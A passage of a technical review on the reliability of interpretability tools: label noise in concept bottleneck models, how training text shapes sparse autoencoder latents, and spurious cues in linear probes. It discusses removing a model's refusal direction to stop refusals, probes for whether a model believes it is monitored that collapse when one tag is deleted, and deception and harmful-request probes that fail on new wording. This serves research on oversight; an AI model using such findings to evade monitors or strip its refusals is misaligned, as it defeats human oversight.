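Most of the errors fall on a minority of the concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise reduces its accuracy by more than the average for all 112 concepts, and 26 concepts (about 23%) meet this definition. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model was right about susceptible concepts only 39.6% of the time, and about the others 98.6% of the time. So nearly all of the 16 concepts it gets wrong on a typical bird are susceptible.

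Some concepts must have above-average losses whenever the losses are unequal, so the existence of such a group means little. But similar concepts were in the group when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random flips, which suggests that something about these concepts makes them vulnerable. The researchers propose that they are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn.

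When a concept is rare, flipping labels can make most of its "present" labels wrong. If 10% of 4,800 training pictures show a red belly and 40% of the labels are flipped, 288 of those 480 pictures are still labeled "present", but so are 1,728 of the 4,320 pictures without a red belly. About six in seven "present" labels are then wrong. The total of 2,016 "present" labels fits the paper's observation that most concepts occurred roughly 2,000 times at this noise level.

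A model trained on such labels could easily learn to answer "absent" too often. It would then miss features that a species has, while still being right about the many it lacks. That would explain why accuracy on the susceptible concepts is below 50%, although the paper does not report how many of those concepts are features the bird actually has.

These concepts also matter most to the model's species prediction. In 189 of the 200 species, the susceptible group included all five concepts with the most weight in the label predictor. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was one of those five in the clean model. After training with 40% noise, it had very little weight, and "orange upper tail" had a negative weight. These weights would mislead someone about how the model recognises the sparrow, even if every concept score were correct.

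### Why human correction does not fully repair the model

Park and colleagues simulated a person who corrects every concept in every test picture. With these corrections, accuracy on CUB was 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels, 95.7% for the model trained with 20% noise, and 53.1% for the model trained with 40% noise. Even with every concept corrected, the model trained with 40% noise was less accurate than the clean model was without corrections.

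This is because a correction replaces a concept score but doesn't change the label predictor's weights, which in these experiments were learned directly from the flipped labels. A person can correct the score to show that the sparrow has a grey back, but the predictor now gives a grey back little weight when predicting "Le Conte's sparrow".

The 99.8% figure is itself too optimistic. All birds of a species share one set of voted labels, so entering all 112 correct values is almost the same as entering the species name. A person working from one photograph could not supply the same values, because parts of the bird are often hidden. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' labels for individual photographs, the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time. Those labels also contain errors, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit.

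People also make mistakes when they correct a model. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their results were optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify a concept. Park and colleagues tested wrong corrections and found that the model trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, while models trained on noisy labels lost considerably more accuracy. Models can partly compensate for such mistakes. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated users gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. A version that allowed for possible errors reached an AUC of 93.7% on CUB, compared with at most 84.0% for the other models.

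Correcting only some of a model's concepts can increase its error, even when each correction is right. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, using models that have only some of the relevant concepts and a side channel for everything else. They corrected concepts one at a time in random orders. In 91.2% of the sequences, the model's average error was at some point higher than before any correction, although the researchers had trained the model to do well once every concept was correct. The increases were mostly small, and an extra training penalty cut the share of such sequences to 51.4%. Missing concepts caused the problem here, rather than wrong labels, but a developer who drops unreliable concepts could create the same problem.

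### Accurate answers from wrong concepts

The drop to 4.0% depends on training the model's two parts separately, as Park and colleagues did in their main experiments. Many developers train both parts together, which lets the model adjust its concept scores to get better answers. With joint training and 40% noise, species accuracy on CUB was 50.1%, but concept accuracy was only 57.3%, so about 48 of the 112 concepts were wrong for a typical bird.

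The gap was wider on AwA2. With joint training, 40% noise lowered accuracy at naming the animal from 88.8% to 81.7%, while concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. This is arguably worse for oversight than the collapse on CUB, because a developer who saw 4% accuracy would know that something was wrong. A model that names four in five animals correctly looks usable, even though the concepts in its explanations would be little more accurate than random guesses.

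Labels written by a language model had a similar effect. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of CUB's concepts apply to each species. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them reached 68.5% accuracy, 5.8 points below the model trained on human labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random had lowered accuracy by almost three times as much.

The likely reason is that ChatGPT labelled whole species. If it wrongly labelled every crow as having a red belly, the label would still help separate crows from other birds, and the model could learn to give crows a high "red belly" score. Flipping labels at random destroys that regularity. If this is right, consistent errors do little damage to a model's answers but still make its explanations false, so accuracy is a poor way to detect them.

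*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) concludes that labels from vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, are not yet an accurate substitute for expert labels. They led to lower concept accuracy and, depending on the dataset, more leakage, which means that a concept score carries information about the answer that its name does not convey. These comparisons depend on the quality of the human labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) used CUB to check labels from a vision-language model, but warned that the results may not reflect the absolute quality of those labels because CUB's own labels are so noisy.

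### Are human mistakes like random flips?

Majority voting works best at removing independent mistakes. CUB has about 30 training photographs of each species. If workers had independently mislabelled a concept in 20% of them, the vote would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Most errors left in the voted labels are therefore ones that many workers shared or that the vote itself created. Park and colleagues added their random flips after the vote, so their results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of the damage in ordinary CUB models.

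More structured noise, such as random errors within a group of related concepts like wing colours, did broadly similar damage, though it hurt concept accuracy slightly more at 40% noise.

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) flipped a larger share of the labels that workers were less sure about. CUB records each worker's certainty about a label on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers flipped 10% of the most certain labels, 20% of the next group, and so on up to 40% of the least certain. With the standard training method, species accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, less than the spread between runs. These models were jointly trained, though, and their concept scores fell more, with the average AUC dropping from 93.7% to 87.6%.

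The best evidence on naturally occurring label errors, rather than artificial ones, comes from skin disease. *SkinCon* (2023) introduced a set of 3,230 skin photographs that dermatologists labelled with 48 clinical concepts. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) removed near-duplicates and compared the labels on light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds ratio for erythema, or redness, was 0.17, so if 60% of the light-skin pictures of a disease had the label, only about 20% of the dark-skin pictures would. Labels for darkened patches were much more common on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 6.2. Labels for papules and scaling, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

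A concept model trained on these labels reproduced the pattern in pictures outside its training set, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. Its inputs did not include the patients' skin type, so it must have learned the pattern from the pictures.

Some of the difference may be real. For example, inflammation more often leaves darkened patches on darker skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so missed labels are the most plausible explanation, but Li and colleagues could not confirm this. They checked captions that other dermatologists had approved and found no sign that the captions mentioned unlabelled redness more often on dark skin. The check covered only 109 pictures, and those dermatologists had seen the same photographs and could have missed the same signs.

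Software for finding label errors did not help much. Li and colleagues took pictures that SkinCon labels as free of redness and tested whether three detectors could pick out the ones whose captions mention redness. The detectors had AUCs between 48% and 65%, while a baseline that used only the name of the disease, not the picture, reached 72%. One of the detectors, confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used on ImageNet, flagged "redness present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. A developer who acted on these flags could delete correct labels and make the pattern stronger.

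### What the remedies recover

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for use. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low error on the training data. This method looks for weights whose error stays low even after the worst small change ε:

minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ρ sets how large the change can be. Weights that fit individual wrong labels closely tend to fail this test. The second remedy is to have a person correct the concepts about which the model is least certain, meaning those with scores closest to 0.5. These are the results for species accuracy on CUB:

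| Training and correction | No added noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no corrections | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| Standard, ten random corrections | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Standard, ten most uncertain concepts corrected | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| Sharpness-aware, no corrections | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| Sharpness-aware, ten most uncertain concepts corrected | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

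The combination works well at 20% noise, where most of the gain comes from choosing which concepts to correct, but it recovers very little at 40%. Sharpness-aware training also barely improves the explanations of jointly trained models. With 40% noise on CUB, it raised concept accuracy from 57.3% to 57.9%.

Correcting the most uncertain concepts works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. That assumption is reasonable for random flips, which give the model conflicting labels for similar pictures. But a model that has learned a consistent error may be confident about it. One detector in the skin study also used the model's uncertainty, though measured differently, and was no better than chance at finding possible missed redness.

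Penaloza and colleagues change the training objective instead. During training, their model draws a concept value at random from its own predictions and learns from the label only if the two differ. If the model gives a label probability p, the standard method adjusts the model with a strength proportional to 1 − p, and theirs with (1 − p)². When p is 0.5, this halves the adjustment. With noise scaled to the workers' certainty, their method's species accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.3%, but its average AUC for concepts fell from 95.2% to 91.3%. Human correction remained useful except at high noise levels such as 40%.

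The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The proof shows that wrong labels distort the adjustments no more than they do under the standard method. But halving every adjustment, including those from correct labels, would also satisfy that bound. And when the model gives a wrong label a probability of 5%, the strength of the adjustment falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, so the label still has nearly its full effect.

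Better labels are the more direct solution, and a developer may not need many of them. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a method that spreads a few expert labels to similar pictures, and reports substantially more accurate concepts than vision-language models gave on their own. Leaving doubtful labels blank may also help. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) found that wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. On one of its datasets, hiding 90% of the concept labels lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 points. So a crowd worker who can't see a bird's tail should probably skip the question rather than guess.

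## Does the text a sparse autoencoder is trained on decide what it can find?

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require labels, so it isn't affected by the annotation errors that harm concept bottleneck models, but researchers still have to choose the training text. The autoencoder learns from the language model's activations on that text and has a fixed number of latents to describe them. A concept that is rare in that text may not get its own latent, even if the language model depends on it when processing other text.

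### Why a rare concept can go missing

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents at once, averaged over all N tokens of the text:

L = (1/N) Σ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)) )

S is the penalty, which differs between designs. The other symbols mean the same as in the first section's formula. A popular design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each token.

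Because the loss is an average, a latent's value depends on how often it helps. Suppose a latent for harmful requests cuts the error by 10 units when it is active, but is active at only one token in a million. It lowers the average error by 0.00001. A latent that separates two senses of a common word might cut the error by only 0.1 units, but if it is active at one token in a thousand, it lowers the average by 0.0001. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training favours the latent for the common word.

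Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured this effect on artificial data. They created 800 concepts in ten equal groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained an autoencoder with only 80 latents. The number of latents that went to group i was roughly

Dᵢ = 80 × pᵢ^1.4 ÷ Σ pⱼ^1.4

where pᵢ is the group's share of the data. With an exponent of 1, each group would get latents in proportion to its frequency. With 1.4, the most common group, which supplies 34% of the data, gets about 38 of the 80 latents. The rarest supplies 3.4% and gets one or two. Real text is much messier than this, so the exponent may not carry over, but the direction of the effect probably does.

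### Two dictionaries for one chat model

An early experiment from 2024 tested whether the choice of training text affects an autoencoder's ability to find a concept that matters for safety. The researchers trained two autoencoders on a middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with only half a billion parameters. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. The researchers put the Pile passages into Qwen's chat format too, so the format alone cannot explain the results.

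The comparison measured how well each dictionary could express the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that removing such a direction from a chat model stops it from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

The researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless requests, then looked for the weighted sum of the top-ranked ones that best rebuilt the refusal direction. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

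The two dictionaries' latents also responded to different text. The chat dictionary's top latent was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's answers, and its second responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words such as "bomb". Using it to monitor refusals would probably produce false alarms on ordinary news reports.

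The researchers then removed each dictionary's closest latent from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent prevented refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

They also trained two autoencoders on the base model, the version of Qwen from before its developers trained it to hold conversations. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task, since the base-model autoencoder trained on chats rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction more closely than the chat-model autoencoder trained on the Pile.

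Ordinary quality scores barely reflected this large difference. Each of the two chat-model autoencoders explained about 81% of the variance in activations on the kind of text it was trained on and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

The researchers acknowledged that they had tested one small model and one autoencoder design, with a single run per dataset. A wider dictionary might have represented refusal even when trained on the Pile. The figure of 32 also depends on how they ranked the latents, because searching every combination might have found a smaller set of Pile latents that worked as well.

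### Could the random seed explain the difference?

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders to make the total similarity as high as possible. Each latent has one vector that detects it and another that adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same latent in the other autoencoder.

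Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text can learn different latents when only their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared across seeds for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, a small research model. When they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. So a large difference between two autoencoders' latents does not by itself prove that their training texts caused it.

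The size of the seed effect depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders, which fix the number of active latents, varied more than the older ReLU type, which limits activity with a penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For ReLU autoencoders, under 1% of latents reappeared that rarely. The Qwen experiment used the ReLU type, which makes chance a less likely explanation for its result, though training with several seeds per dataset would have tested this more directly.

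Rare latents are the least reproducible. Song and colleagues chose settings that made training runs of TopK autoencoders for Pythia 160M agree as much as possible, then paired the latents across runs. The pairs had an average similarity of about 0.80, which is not comparable with the 30% of latents that passed a cut-off. Latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active ones. If refusals are rare in the training text, whether they get a clean latent may therefore depend partly on the seed.

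In the GPT-2 experiment, longer training reduced the share of unstable latents until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided the region differently, so two dictionaries can contain similar information without having the same latents.

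*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, compares the two effects directly. The post reports these results for TopK autoencoders with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small:

| What differed between the two autoencoders | Latents that matched |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | about 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
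| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a synthetic collection of simple stories, while the other three collections consist largely or partly of web text. Changing the text left about half as many matches as changing the seed, even between the two most similar collections. The matching method lets several latents share a partner, which probably makes all the percentages too high, but this affects every row and the gap is wide. The results are therefore good evidence that the text has an effect beyond chance, at least in GPT-2 small, the only model tested.

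The choice of text can also affect how much the seed matters. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on text generated by the Pythia models themselves and compared this with training on collections of instructions, which these models had never learned to follow. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders trained with two different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, 22% on each of two instruction collections, and 13% on a third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN made a noticeable difference, lowering the share from 71% to 61%.

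Cho and colleagues suggest that training a sparse autoencoder on text unlike anything the model has learned produces "fake features", which reflect the text rather than the model. They counted a latent as fake if it was active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on the model's own text gave fewer fake latents than training on web text in five of seven models. However, the Pile gave more reproducible dictionaries than self-generated text in all five models where they compared the two. There is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding very unfamiliar text than for replacing web text with the model's own.

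The amount of training text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK-type autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller data sizes. A developer who checked only reconstruction could conclude that training was complete while most of the latents were still likely to change.

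### Does a dictionary from web text still work on a chat model?

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on instructions and conversations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders trained on a base model remain useful after this further training. They used six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents and was trained on 2 billion tokens of general text.

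The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from general text to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the model also changed from the base version to the chat version. This agrees with the earlier Qwen result that the text matters more than the version of the model. The newer Qwen 2.5 models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in their original training data.

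The proposed explanation, feature drift, is that further training mostly changes when existing concepts become active and creates few new ones. The autoencoder could still rebuild the chat model's activations on tokens where they clearly differed from the base model's, but it used a different set of latents. Only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model on these tokens were active in both.

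Their test on refusal shows how much a dictionary trained on general text can still contain. For Gemma 2 2B, they picked the latents that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with that direction, and a combination of 64 reached 0.51. When they removed the combined direction from the model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from about 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true refusal direction. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests.

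So an autoencoder that was never trained on the chat model could still express what was needed to control refusal, but only across dozens of latents. The same is probably true of the Pile dictionary in the Qwen experiment. The training text may affect whether a concept gets one recognisable latent more than whether the dictionary can express it at all. An overseer who reads latents one at a time could still easily miss a concept spread over 64 of them.

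Galichin and colleagues also picked 64 latents by the same method from the base model's activations. Only five were in both sets, and removing the direction built from the base model's set still left about 70% of answers safe. An overseer who picked latents to watch before chat training would therefore have picked mostly the wrong ones.

### Choosing a latent with one set of questions

Even when a dictionary has a suitable latent, a researcher has to find it, usually by checking which latents best separate two sets of examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of those examples matters. They studied answerability, a model's ability to recognise whether it has enough information to answer a question. They used existing autoencoders with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2, so the dictionary's training text stayed the same.

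The researchers selected latents using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. On new SQuAD questions, the best latent distinguished answerable from unanswerable ones with about 80% accuracy. The researchers then tested these latents on other kinds of question. In one set, they gave the values of two variables and asked for a result that might depend on a third. In another, they named a person and asked for the person's age, which the model might be able to give for a famous actor but not for an unknown name.

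At one layer, several of the latents found using SQuAD did well on the equations and a few did well on the celebrity questions, but they did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. At an earlier layer, most did badly on the celebrity questions too. A direct search at that earlier layer found latents that worked well on each of these sets, but the search on SQuAD had missed them. Combining several SQuAD latents improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

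When Heindrich and colleagues selected latents on BoolQ instead, the results were considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions came from pairing a question with the passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can lack an answer. A researcher who searched with such a set could conclude that the dictionary has no general answerability latent, when the problem was the search examples.

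The study doesn't show how different training text would have affected the dictionary. It covers one model family, and the researchers say they chose simple search methods because those are commonly used.

### Would a benchmark show the gap?

Developers often compare autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests and concluded that researchers should avoid two of them.

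The first of these is Spurious Correlation Removal. The tester trains a classifier on misleading data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Chanin ran a version of the test on artificial data whose true concepts were known. At the test's standard setting, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 latents removed, better dictionaries tended to score lower.

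The second, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether removing the latents for one class, such as a profession, leaves other classes unaffected. At the standard setting, its score had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true concepts. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training continued, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse.

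The other tests were sounder but noisy. Chanin trained four similar autoencoders with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven measures could reliably distinguish the four autoencoders despite the random variation between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test measures whether a few latents can identify a concept, and it uses 113 datasets, while the older version uses five.

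The audit compared designs and stages of training, not training texts, so it didn't measure how well these tests would detect a switch from the Pile to chats. They may detect it poorly, because all six use base models, which have not yet learned to refuse as chat models do. A dictionary could do well on all six tests and still have no clear latent for refusal.

The audit also weakens part of the argument that autoencoders need little data. Ghosh and colleagues used both faulty tests, among others, to conclude that training on a small amount of text often preserves an autoencoder's behaviour. Their figures for reconstruction and matching latents don't depend on those tests.

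### How the latents get their labels

A language model usually labels each latent by reading excerpts that activate it, often the ones that activate it most strongly. To grade a label, a second model uses it to predict which excerpts in a fresh set activate the latent.

The training text influences which latents exist, and the text used to label them limits how well anyone can describe them. A latent that responds to harmful requests may get a vague label if the labelling text contains few such requests, or no label if nothing in that text activates it.

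Many labels are poor at predicting when their latents are active. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label all the latents of two Pythia autoencoders, then tested each label on 100 excerpts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. Random guessing should score about 0.5. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. One latent's label, "Punctuation marks", scored 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

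A high score can also be misleading. In the same study, a label describing one latent as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87. The label may be so specific because the Pile contains many court opinions. The latent might also respond to abbreviations in railway timetables, but the label will still score well if the test excerpts come from a corpus with many court opinions and few timetables.

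Some labels can score highly even when the model has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. This can happen because a random network still responds to the same word in similar ways, so a latent can track a word in the text even though the model doesn't use it. Comparing runs with different seeds exposed the problem, since very few of the random model's latents reappeared from one run to the next.

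A latent's label can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Ghosh and colleagues matched latents from an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens with the closest latents in a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. One latent's label described medical topics, particularly cancer, while its match's label described mathematical expressions and code. Their vectors were only moderately similar, so the two latents probably represent different things. Another pair, with very similar vectors, had nearly identical labels about comparative words, such as those that come before "than".

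The wording of a latent's description can hint at how reproducible the latent is. In the GPT-2 experiment, 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. The language model GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

Ghosh and colleagues trained some autoencoders on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible and others on a random selection of the same size. The first group had higher label scores in 79% of comparisons but tended to rebuild the model's activations less accurately. A developer who chose training data to maximise label scores could therefore get an autoencoder that is easier to interpret but captures less of what the model does.

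Public websites let anyone look up a latent's label and the excerpts it is based on. An auditor could estimate how many of these labels are wrong by drawing latents at random and testing each label on text from a different corpus. The auditor could also count the offensive excerpts in the same sample to see how much of the hateful text that audits have found in web data reaches the sites' readers.

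## Do linear probes on language models detect the concept or quirks of their training examples?

To train a linear probe, a developer needs only texts with and without the property the probe should detect, not a dictionary of latents or a language model to label them. If the two groups of texts also differ in some other way, the probe may learn that difference instead, and measuring its accuracy may not reveal the mistake.

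### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

To train a probe, the developer runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a common version, which averages over the text's n tokens:

p = σ( (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the sum, over all texts, of

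−ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)

where ℓ is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation uses only activations and labels, so any difference that separates the two groups will lower the sum.

Suppose a developer collects 100 honest statements that all end in a full stop and 100 deceptive ones that don't. The developer trains a probe on 80 of each and tests it on the other 40. A probe that detects deception would classify all 40 correctly, and so would a probe that detects full stops. Testing on a thousand more statements from the same source wouldn't distinguish the two probes, but adding a full stop to every deceptive test statement would, because the full-stop probe would then classify every statement as honest and score 50%.

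A real probe may well pick up both the concept and the quirks of its training examples. Suppose every honest statement in the training set ends with a full stop and no deceptive one does. One activation is 2 for statements with a full stop and −2 for those without, and another is 0.5 for honest statements and −0.5 for deceptive ones. The difference between the two groups' averages is (4, 1), so a probe built from it multiplies the first activation by 4 and adds the second. An honest statement with a full stop scores 8.5, and a deceptive one without scores −8.5. But a deceptive statement with a full stop scores 7.5, almost as high as the honest one, even though the probe makes some use of honesty.

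*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. One sparse autoencoder latent separated the two groups with an AUC of 82% (guessing gives 50%), but it responded mainly to punctuation. An ordinary probe had the same problem, and was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile.

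### Nurses and professors

Researchers use Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, to test ways of removing an unwanted association from a classifier. They train a probe to tell nurses from professors on biographies in which gender perfectly predicts profession, then test it on biographies in which it doesn't. With a small Pythia model, such a probe was right 63% of the time, while one trained on balanced biographies reached 93%.

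A 2024 method called SHIFT tries to repair the first probe without balanced data. Researchers list the SAE latents that most affect the probe's answers, and a person picks out those that concern gender. Removing 55 of these latents raised accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%.

Other researchers later found a much simpler repair. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new probe, which reached 93.7% on an early layer but only 86.5% on the layer from the original experiment. With a different model, they removed the same words and trained a probe on the average of each biography's token embeddings, which are the vectors a model looks up before its first layer does any processing. That probe reached 92.7%.

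Individual words in the Bias in Bios biographies indicate both profession and gender. A method can succeed on this dataset just by cancelling the effect of "she" and "her", so its success is weak evidence that it could remove an association that depends on the meaning of a whole passage. The results don't show that SHIFT would fail on harder data. Deleting words works only if someone knows which words to delete, and nobody could write such a list to distinguish an assistant that does what its user wants from one that does what looks good to the user.

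### Control tasks and surface baselines

A probe can also score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a probe sorts words into 45 types such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

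A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got much of its real-task score by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks may be trivial and unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task.

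Control tasks also miss faults like the full stops. If the developer gave the 200 statements random labels, a linear probe would do no better than guessing on held-out statements. The original probe would therefore look highly selective even though it detects punctuation.

One way to check whether a probe relies on quirks of its training examples is to compare it with a baseline classifier that uses only surface statistics, such as a text's length, words and punctuation. If the baseline separates the groups of examples as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond those statistics. A 2026 proposal for a validity audit of probes would require a probe's AUC on held-out, balanced examples to exceed 50% by at least 3 points and that of every surface baseline by at least 2.

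The audit's first example was a probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored. Its AUC fell from 100% to 50% when the probe's developer deleted one tag that marked the monitored conversations. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 88%. A probe for refusal did much better. On harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same trigger words, its AUC was 97%, compared with 59% for a text baseline.

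A baseline can only detect a dataset fault that affects the statistics it measures. For example, a baseline that counts words but ignores punctuation would miss a fault involving full stops.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

Probes for harmful requests have done very badly on some new datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two new collections of harmful requests.

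A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, since a probe might miss most harmful requests and still score them higher than harmless ones. But it can't explain the worst cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.4% of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 5.4% of Dolly, a set of harmless ones. One likely reason is that the probe's harmful training examples were questions, while its harmless ones, from a set called Alpaca, were mostly instructions, like AdvBench's requests.

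A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same cues, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from requests but keep the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o paraphrased some of them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrased requests as harmless.

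Phrasing clearly mattered, though the last test may exaggerate its effect. Its harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions written by a language model, so the probes may have classified the paraphrases as harmless partly because they were machine-written too. Single words also caused false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

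Training probes on varied examples helps considerably, as the trouble with BoolQ in the answerability study would suggest. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets and tested probes on a dataset left out of training. It cites an earlier finding that AUC is 8 to 16 points lower in this kind of test than on familiar datasets. That loss is substantial but much milder than the collapse in accuracy Wang and colleagues found with a single harmful dataset, though accuracy and AUC aren't directly comparable.

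In a related test on unseen sources, the probes' AUC was 93% for a Llama model and 96% for a Qwen model, but only 74% for a Gemma model. Adding an instruction to classify the user's message, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction, raised the AUC for Gemma to 93%. Across the datasets, asking the Llama and Gemma models to sort messages into "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking them to use "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

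### What do lie detectors detect?

To train a probe for deception, a developer needs examples of a model being dishonest. Many developers instruct the model to lie and label the examples by instruction. In one such design, the same true scientific facts follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Even the statements labeled dishonest are true, so the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction.

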